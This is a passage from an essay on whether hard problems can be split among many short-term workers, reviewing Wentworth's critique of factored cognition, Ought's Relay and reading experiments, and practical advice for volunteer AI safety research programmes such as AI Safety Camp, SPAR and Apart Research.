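One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would write a much better one than the pair would. Businesses have had this problem for centuries and would pay well for a general solution, yet he knows of none. This example differs from Ought's experiments, though, because every Relay player could read the same puzzle.

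Wentworth accepted that some work splits well, citing assembly lines. He objected that a plan for making AI safe would have to split a great many problems, including the subproblems of its subproblems, and that the plan could fail if there were even one that people can't split without missing something crucial. If people can split 99% of subproblems, and a project contains 300 independent ones, the chance that people can split all of them is about 5%.

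This calculation assumes that nobody has another way to solve the few problems that remain. A human organisation can give such a problem to one person for a month. In the training scheme that interested Ought, each round produces a stronger model, and one commenter argued that an early failure matters little as long as the next round does better. A later model might solve a problem whole that an earlier model could not split. That helps only if the early rounds work well enough to produce the stronger model.

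### Checking his account of Relay

Wentworth presented Relay as confirming what anyone who has worked at a company would expect. Several details in his account differ from the organisers' own report, Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020).

He wrote that each player had five minutes, though he said he wasn't sure of the figure. Players actually had ten minutes. The difference matters because a player who needs three minutes to read and two to write notes would have no time left in a five-minute turn.

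He also passed on a participant's story. Players spent their turns catching up, the notes were mostly useless, people repeated each other's work, and eventually one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth wrote that this basically matched the official account. It does match on the messy notes and the time spent catching up. But Goldhaber and Evans didn't mention a lone solver, and they described players of Prize Strings quickly building on each other's work until they had the answer. Relay players solved only four puzzles, including Prize Strings, so the story can be true of at most three. It also doesn't cover Empty Chairs, where seven players improved one solution in turn without finishing it.

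The participant may still be right about those three puzzles. If so, the earlier players contributed nothing to the answers, and Relay contains even less evidence that splitting works than the figure of four suggests. The saved versions of the notes and code could settle this, but the organisers published step-by-step histories for only three puzzles, of which only Prize Strings was solved.

The dates don't fit either. Wentworth recalled that in the summer of 2019 Christiano told him about an upcoming Ought experiment, and that he asked Christiano what the fallback plan was for when it inevitably failed. Relay had ended in November 2018. By the summer of 2019 Ought was running the music-review game and had not yet started the film-review experiment. Wentworth may have meant one of these, or misremembered the year. Either way, his prediction can't count as a forecast of Relay, the only Ought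 experiment he describes.

### A supporter who also expected Relay to fail

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind who was more hopeful about splitting, predicted before anyone had played that ten-minute turns would make one of the harder Project Euler puzzles nearly impossible, because it is difficult to explain an idea even to a copy of yourself. He expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long as one person. For a puzzle that takes one person five hours, that is more than 250 hours, or 1,500 turns, whereas all the Relay games together lasted 47 hours.

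Shah thought a 45-minute puzzle much more feasible. He found it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four, work out the answer alone and explain the method to later players, who would write the code. The participant's story is similar, except that the later players had nothing left to do.

Supporters and critics both expected Relay to go badly, so its failure does little to decide between them. For example, suppose a critic gives Relay a 5% chance of solving most of its puzzles and a supporter gives it 15%. Someone undecided between them should favour the critic by only 53 to 47 after a failure, but the supporter by 75 to 25 after a success. These percentages are invented, but with any similar numbers a success would have been much stronger evidence than a failure.

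Goldhaber drew no conclusion from the games about whether hard problems can be split in general, and he and Evans pointed out that Relay is less relevant if the tree is the kind of splitting that matters. Relay players had more context than the strict method allows, so their difficulties are a bad sign for it. But they also had no scheduler, no fixed form for questions and answers, and no training in how to divide a problem, which may explain some of those difficulties.

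### Shared goals and free labour

Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in alignment discussions, said he was sceptical of the endless tree for several reasons, but objected that Wentworth had generalised from human institutions to groups of identical AI systems without showing that the same problems would arise. Real people have different interests, even when most of them mean well. They are also expensive, so institutions have to economise on them. He asked whether coordination would still be scarce if extra coordinators cost almost nothing.

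His argument came from the economics of firms. Economists explain why large firms exist, or why markets waste resources, using models in which the participants want different things. If everyone in these models wanted the same thing, most of the waste would disappear, and it would be puzzling that people work in large firms instead of selling their services to each other one job at a time.

Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same literature. He thought that the hard part of running a group is often finding out who contributed what and what trade-offs each choice involves, and that people need this information even when nobody is trying to cheat. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where almost everyone wanted the company to succeed, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He also doubted that cheap coordinators would help much. If adding coordinators kept helping,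 he reasoned, most institutions would spend the largest part of their budgets on coordination, and they don't.

Another commenter supported him with an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then agreed that anyone could take any risk if they estimated it and paid the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. Negotiation fell sharply. The housemates had trusted each other to be honest all along, but had lacked a quick way to tell each other how much a risk mattered. Wei Dai accepted this, but replied that laborious work is less of a problem when labour is free, and that conflicting interests add a further loss because people misstate their costs.

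Ought's reading sessions bear on half of this disagreement. The participants all wanted the right answers and had no obvious reason to mislead each other, but they never settled on norms for using their time budgets. That fits Wentworth's view that shared goals don't remove the need to coordinate. With seven to ten people and one hour a week, the sessions were too small to test the claim about free labour.

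Shah added that many copies of one AI model need to work out a set of rules for cooperating only once, whereas every member of a human organisation has to learn them, so the copies could use much more elaborate rules on the same budget. Wentworth accepted this difference, but replied that if the plan relies on it, its supporters should make it central and test such rules on people as a high priority. He gave Ought credit for doing roughly that.

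Wentworth raised one danger that more labour could make worse. Someone deep in the tree might ignore their question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, people above will pass it on whether or not it is true. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive would travel furthest, even if everyone meant well. Ought's trees were too small to show this, although its film-review judges were often too trusting. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if the group could also run experiments to check its beliefs.

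### Companies that grow by hiring

One commenter took the opposite view, arguing that companies wouldn't keep hiring if extra people got in each other's way. The commenter wrote that among start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, sale value rises roughly in line with headcount, and nearly all that sell for over $100 million have more than 100 employees.

Wentworth thought success mostly causes hiring, not the reverse, and pointed out that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also said the comparison was beside the point. A hundred people can obviously get more done in a month than one person, since they have a hundred times the hours. Factored cognition requires them to do so without anyone taking on a large part of the work.

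A later commenter, drawing on a handful of projects, mostly in programming, suggested a rule of thumb that output grows with the square root of the number of people, so 100 people produce ten times as much as one. The commenter called this a crackpot model based on a small sample, and it fits the measured cases badly. It implies that a group of seven or eight needs between two and three times as much labour as one person to get the same result. The microtask programmers needed much less than that, while Ought's reading figures suggest much more.

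Companies are weak evidence for or against splitting work among isolated workers. Employees usually know what their company is trying to do and have months to learn their part of it, so the success of some firms doesn't show that strangers working for ten minutes each could do the same work. Some of the trouble in failing firms comes from rivalry and bad incentives that Ought's participants mostly didn't face.

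### Engineers who need the same knowledge

A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams argued that design work is hard to split. Ten people can design a better and more complex device than any of them could alone, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. The commenter thought that replacing them with a hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

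This happens because a short description of one part usually leaves out something that matters for another. At one job the commenter had worked on algorithms, laser specifications, chip specifications and customer requirements, though they weren't the best person for each. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and the team sometimes solved a chip problem by realizing that the customer needed something slightly different from what they had assumed.

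A worker who received only the question "Which laser meets this specification?" would look for a laser, and might report that none did at a reasonable price. The person who asked could then ask someone else about the algorithm. The tree can recover this way only if the first worker explains which requirement caused the trouble and the person above suspects the algorithm. Each attempt takes another round of questions, and no one in the tree may ever see both of the facts that together make the solution obvious.

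This is one person's experience, but the alias that misled Li and colleagues' workers is an example of the same problem. The programming crowds probably did better partly because the researchers had already divided the program into functions that depended on each other only in known ways. Working out that division is the part of the engineer's job that requires overlapping knowledge.

### Trees that no human trial could reach

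Supporters also reply that Ought's trials were so small that they could hardly have succeeded even if the idea is sound. A reader separately asked one supporter of the training scheme whether it could work even if no group of people with limited time ever solved the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. The supporter said it could, and didn't expect a small number of people to solve the exercise without additional tricks. Ought had discussed from early on reaching larger trees by having software reuse earlier steps or by training models to do them.

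The sizes involved support this reply. Ought's experiments in the second half of 2018 took about 100 hours in total, enough for 4,000 workspaces of 90 seconds each. If every participant asked three subquestions, that would be enough for one tree with seven levels below the main question, while a tree with eight would take nearly 250 hours. By contrast, the model in Shah's version of the training scheme imitates a group of 2¹⁰⁰ helpers, about a million trillion trillion, after 100 rounds in which each helper can ask two others. Ought also noted that neither Mosaic nor Relay supported automation, so the trials lacked the feature that was supposed to make large trees practical.

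But in December 2018 Ought described its early aim as only reaching the stage where groups could reliably solve "simple" problems in pieces, and it published no result that met this aim. The size of the tree of subproblems that a textbook exercise would need can't explain failure on simple problems. Poor software, lack of practice and lack of time could still explain it.

Wentworth saw a more basic problem with blaming the failures on small scale. In his experience, bureaucracies get worse as they grow. That might change at enormous sizes, but one could say the same of any failing method, and he wanted some other reason to take the possibility seriously. If every failure in a feasible experiment is blamed on scale, no experiment with people can count against the idea of splitting up hard problems.

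Shah's position can be tested, because he agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the one before. A small group of people with 15 minutes each should beat one such person, and a medium group should beat a small one. By this standard Relay was a modest success, unless the participant's lone solver was responsible for the solutions. The chains solved four puzzles, and a lone player who had to stop after ten minutes would probably have solved few. But Ought published no solution rates by length of chain, and the longest chain failed.

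### Results that would have changed minds

A commenter on the rant predicted that trading real-world examples for and against splitting would be endless and uninteresting, and suggested that the field borrow methods such as preregistration from other disciplines. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that existing companies provide far more evidence than new experiments could, at far lower cost. He told another commenter that he might change his mind if his examples of costly coordination turned out to be false or extremely unusual.

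A better result in Relay probably would not have convinced him. He already accepted that some problems can be split, and a solved Project Euler puzzle would have been one more example. His argument requires only one problem that can't be split, so no list of successes can refute it. That makes his claim about alignment as hard to test with small trials as the claim he attacked. Success on open-ended work would have been stronger evidence, especially if the group had used rules agreed in advance and nobody had done a large share of the work.

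Wei Dai asked for a theoretical model in which coordination stays difficult even though everyone has the same goal and labour is free. Wentworth admitted that economists usually explain prices by assuming that people's goals differ. Such a model would have answered Wei Dai's main objection without any experiment.

Shah said, looking back, that he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder puzzles. He also suspected, without much confidence, that Relay players could have done much better with a procedure designed beforehand. If a stable, practiced team had failed under those conditions, that would have been evidence against his view, but Ought never published results from its Relay teams.

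By 2022 Ought no longer thought this question had a single answer. When asked about Wentworth's rant, Ought's staff called it an interesting perspective. They worried that they might apply splitting too widely in their own product, and said an important part of their research was to find out where it is useful, competitive or necessary.

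## What follows for volunteer research projects

Ought's results show the harm that splitting does in an extreme case. It should do less harm in most volunteer projects, because volunteers can know a project's goal and stay for months. It will still do some, because access to the whole project only helps people who have time to read about it, as some Relay players found.

### Five pieces of advice

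The evidence best supports giving volunteers self-contained tasks, each with an automatic check. In Aghayi and LaToza's experiment, splitting a program into single functions took only 20 to 30% more labour, and Relay players quickly solved Prize Strings, which came with a test.

That evidence comes from programming and puzzles, where checks are easy to write. In research the coordinator usually has to invent them. A volunteer who reports a paper's finding can copy out the sentence that states it, and a program can confirm that the sentence is in the paper. This catches careless and made-up answers, but not quotations that mean something else in context, which is how several false claims got past Ought's film-review judges. The coordinator can also mix in a few papers whose answers she already knows, to see which volunteers get them wrong.

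Keeping the same volunteers is also good advice, but there is less evidence for it. Ought recommended it without publishing a test. The best argument for it is that returning volunteers save time by not repeating the first reading.

Somebody who understands the whole project should divide the work, full time if possible. In December 2018 Ought decided to hire a person whose main job would be running experiments. A year later its staff took over devising strategies, because participants had not developed good ones through play. In the crowd studies that went well, the researchers had divided the work beforehand. But nobody has compared projects with and without a person dividing the work full time, so this recommendation is an inference from several consistent cases.

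Few volunteer projects can afford to pay someone full-time to split research into tasks, and someone doing it part-time can supply only a limited number of volunteers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lead has ten hours a week, and that a two-hour task takes her 30 minutes to specify and 15 minutes to check. She can give 13 volunteers one task each per week, or 20 if a program does the checking. If specifying a task takes her as long as doing it, she should do it herself.

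The fourth piece of advice is to pay for handoff notes or, if a project has no money, to count them as finished work, because writing them takes time from the work people came to do. The studies of programmers' activity records and hospital handoffs are fairly good evidence that better notes help, but neither tested whether paying people leads them to write better notes.

Notes are most useful when many people will read them. If a lead spends five hours writing a summary that cuts each newcomer's reading from three hours to one, the project saves time overall once three newcomers have used it. If only one person joins, the project loses three hours.

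Finally, a project should plan for several people to make each judgement. Voting removes unrelated mistakes, but not mistakes that everyone makes because they all lack the same clue, as in Li and colleagues' mystery.

### Two hundred papers and one fact

An example with invented figures shows where short tasks suit volunteers. A project needs to know whether each of 200 papers reports a particular fact, such as the use of a placebo. Three volunteers each spend 15 minutes on every paper, or 150 hours in total. They disagree about 40 papers, and an expert settles each dispute in ten minutes, or 6 hours and 40 minutes in total.

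Ten volunteers working two hours a week would finish in seven and a half weeks. Nobody has to wait for anybody else, and a volunteer who quits after one session has still completed eight readings.

Forty disputes also give a hint of how good the readers are. If the answer is always yes or no, and the readers make unrelated mistakes, three readers will disagree about a fifth of the papers when each of them is right about 93% of the time. The same accuracy gives the results of using fewer readers, assuming that the expert is always right:

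| Readers per paper | Volunteer hours | Disputes | Expert hours | Wrong answers that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | none | none | about 14 |
| 2 | 100 | about 27 | about 4.5 | about 1 |
| 3 | 150 | 40 | about 6.7 | probably none |

The second and third readers each take 50 hours, but the second removes about 13 errors and the third removes about one. A project with an expert available could stop at two readers unless a single error would do serious damage. Without an expert, three readers make more sense, because a majority vote would leave about three wrong answers.

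The calculation doesn't hold if readers tend to make the same mistakes. A paper might use the word "placebo" only when it discusses somebody else's trial, and three hurried readers could all conclude that its own trial used one. The expert can check for shared mistakes by rereading 20 of the papers on which everyone agreed, which takes her a little over three hours. If a tenth of the agreed answers were wrong, she would have an 88% chance of finding at least one error.

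Splitting the work doesn't reduce total labour here. The expert could read all 200 papers in 50 hours at the volunteers' speed, so the three-reader version uses about three and a half volunteer hours for each expert hour it saves. That is worthwhile if the expert is busy and the volunteers have nothing more useful to do. A language model could do one of the three readings, since Reppert and colleagues' method was already very accurate on the placebo question with models that are now several years old.

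### A theory project at two hours a week

The same volunteer can do much less on a theory project. In this second invented example, she has two hours a week for four weeks. She needs three hours to read the background before she can contribute, and half an hour in each later week to remember where she left off.

| Week | Background reading | Resuming | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | none | none |
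| 2 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 3 | none | 30 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 4 | none | 30 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Total | 3 hours | 1 hour 30 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |

She contributes 3.5 useful hours out of 8. Four different people who each came for one week would have contributed nothing, because none of them would have finished the reading.

A volunteer gets much more useful work done if she stays longer. Over 13 weeks at two hours a week, 17 of her 26 hours would be useful. Working more hours each week helps even more. At ten hours a week for four weeks, 35.5 of her 40 hours would be useful.

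The calculation should also include the lead's time. If she talks to the volunteer for half an hour a week, she spends two hours over four weeks to get three and a half hours of the volunteer's work. If she works twice as fast as a newcomer, she could have done that work herself in an hour and three-quarters, so the project ends up slightly behind. It may still gain a trained person who stays, which is a good reason to accept the loss, but then the coordinator should plan for training and not count on the output.

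### Whole projects in current AI safety programmes

Several AI safety programmes already organise people who work part-time, usually without pay. AI Safety Camp forms online teams around projects that a lead has proposed. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Apart Research runs short hackathons, called research sprints, where teams produce a small piece of research.

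According to AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, everyone on a team works ten hours a week and joins a weekly meeting. In *Apps now open for Spring 2026*, SPAR asks mentors to propose projects that fit three months of work at 5 to 20 hours a week per person.

| | AI Safety Camp, 2026 | SPAR, spring 2026 | Apart Research sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A project, usually for three to five people | A project, for as many people as the mentor can supervise | A small original project |
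| Length | 14 weeks | 13 weeks | Usually a weekend |
| Time per person | About 140 hours | About 65 to 260 hours | Up to a weekend |
| Supervision | A lead who works on the project and a weekly meeting | A mentor for 2 to 10 hours a week, and regular written reports | Local organisers at some sites |

All three programs hand out whole projects. Even SPAR's minimum of five hours a week is more than double what the volunteer in the theory example could give, and the program lasts three times as long. If their overheads matched hers, someone working SPAR's minimum would do about 56 useful hours out of 65, and a member of an AI Safety Camp team would do about 130 out of 140, before subtracting time for meetings.

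Each programme also decides much of a project before the newcomers arrive. Project leads at AI Safety Camp work on their plans with an organiser for up to three weeks after they apply, and *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp* suggests that leads with very ambitious ideas pick a smaller sub-goal. Leads must have research experience and give at least ten hours a week. SPAR usually wants mentors with the experience of a late-stage PhD student, while many of its mentees have never done research. So the person who plans the project knows far more than the people who join it, which matches the advice about splitting.

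Some of the teams' work does divide into smaller pieces. *AI Safety Camp 11* describes a project to start a YouTube channel, in which each member writes at least one script and probably specialises in something like editing or filming. In another, members look up the contact details of people who campaign against harms from AI and write to them. Each message is close to a self-contained task, and members could send hundreds without knowing whom the others had written to. In a third project, the team simulates a market in permits for computing power when inspectors can't see everything, and delivers the code, a short paper and a checklist for regulators. That work would be much harder to cut into two-hour pieces.

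*AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* gives some idea of how teams divided their work in 2025:

- One team studied an existing system for automating research in the early weeks, then split into three groups with separate topics.
- Members of another mostly ran their own projects and met once a week to discuss them.
- Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, lectured to his four team members weekly and also met each of them alone most weeks. Two became co-authors of his paper.
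- Four people who tested ways to detect deception in language models submitted a workshop paper after about a month and a half.
- The largest team listed 23 members and reported preliminary results.

These are the teams' own summaries, and they don't show which arrangement worked best. But the first team's approach avoids one of Relay's problems. Everyone learns the background together before splitting up, so each person does the reading once and then keeps a topic.

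### Published results without completion rates

It is hard to tell how often such projects succeed. When AI Safety Camp asked for donations to its eleventh edition, it listed seven papers, $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began there, 10 organisations founded by alumni and 43 jobs in the field. Those successes cover the camp's whole history, and the tenth edition alone had 32 projects. The list omits how many projects finished and how many of the people would have found similar jobs anyway.

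SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* states that most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors, but gives no count. SPAR's public events don't provide a reliable completion rate, because teams can present unfinished projects and the numbers of projects offered and presented don't describe the same set. For spring 2025, *Apply now to SPAR* listed 46 projects, and the final Demo Day that May showed more than 40, according to SPAR (2025), which would suggest a rate of at least 87%. But for autumn 2025, SPAR advertised more than 80 projects, while *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* listed more than 90, so SPAR must have added projects or rounded loosely.

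*Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* reports that at this one site of the sprint, 33 people came on the first day and 25 submitted a report. Most had never done AI safety research, and the organiser had never attended a hackathon. Three-quarters is a high share for beginners, though it doesn't measure the quality of the reports. The share may be lower elsewhere. An Apart hackathon in January 2026 drew over 500 participants and 70 submitted projects, or about seven people per project. Unless the teams were unusually large, many participants probably submitted nothing.

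Apart as a whole reports more than 6,000 participants in 55 events and 22 peer-reviewed papers, about one paper for every 270 participants. Its organisers found that one day is never enough for an original project, and that teams often have no working code or settled idea on the last morning but still hand in good work that evening. A sprint has no week-long break in the middle, so participants avoid the half-hour that the theory volunteer spends each week getting back into the work.

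Supervising and organising volunteer projects takes money and time. To run 25 projects, AI Safety Camp planned to pay two organisers $30,500 each, or about $2,400 per project, on top of each lead's 140 unpaid hours. For its next edition, it wants to examine each proposal's research assumptions more rigorously before accepting it. SPAR's organiser, Kairos, has far more money. *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* announced the funding in 2026. The money lets Kairos handle administration for mentors, who get help with their projects in return for their time.

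None of this proves that short tasks would fail. These programmes exist largely to train researchers, and people learn more from a whole project than from 200 identical readings. They also select their participants. The camp had 405 applications for those 32 projects, so its teams are more committed than volunteers who simply turn up. Few people with only two hours a week can join any of the three programmes, so a task like the paper survey is more realistic for them.

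### Möhn's public platform

Richard Möhn, a reader of Ought's progress reports, suggested in 2019 that the experiments might need many more participants. He imagined a public website, modelled on the programming forum Stack Overflow, with enough users to take one hard question through the whole process of splitting and answering within three hours at any time of day. Researchers could then try a new idea several times a week, whereas Ought held its reading sessions about once a week. The site would also collect examples for training AI systems.

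He estimated that two to five people would need 5 to 15 months to build the site. It would then need between 600 and 36,000 users, and attracting them would take 1 to 22 months if it grew half as fast as Stack Overflow had. The ranges are wide because he was unsure of almost every input. A question might need anywhere from 15 to 300 workspaces, and between a tenth and seven-tenths of users might be active. He called the estimates sloppy and wasn't confident that the exercise was useful.

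He assumed that each user could work on only 10 to 70% of a question's workspaces before picking up clues about the rest. This limit matters only if users must be isolated, so a volunteer project that lets people see everything can drop it. If the number of users needed falls in proportion, the project would need 10 to 70% as many people. But even the low end of his range for users needed is more than five times the number who signed up for Relay.

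Stuhlmüller replied that a platform of this kind was plausible in the long run. He thought, however, that scaling up at any earlier point instead of refining the setup would have been a mistake, because Ought's experiments were still changing from week to week. He was judging his own decision, but the timing supports his view. Building and filling the site would have taken an estimated 6 to 37 months, and Ought ended its judging experiments at the end of 2019. On all but the quickest estimates, the site would have opened too late to help with them.

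Another reader doubted that numbers were the problem. He gave the example of a theoretical physics question that takes at least six years of study to understand, and asked why dividing it should be easier than answering it. He wrote that universities usually give subproblems to a few closely supervised students. He had only once seen a large group of students work on one problem, and by then somebody had already divided it well and needed people to try many settings. Möhn thought someone who knew the subject could list approaches for others to pursue, but agreed that turning a big question into short ones loses a lot of information, perhaps too much to recover.

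Stuhlmüller's advice takes little time to follow. In the survey of 200 papers, trying out the instructions on ten papers with three readers takes seven and a half hours. If the readers understand the question differently, the coordinator can rewrite it before anyone starts on the other 190.
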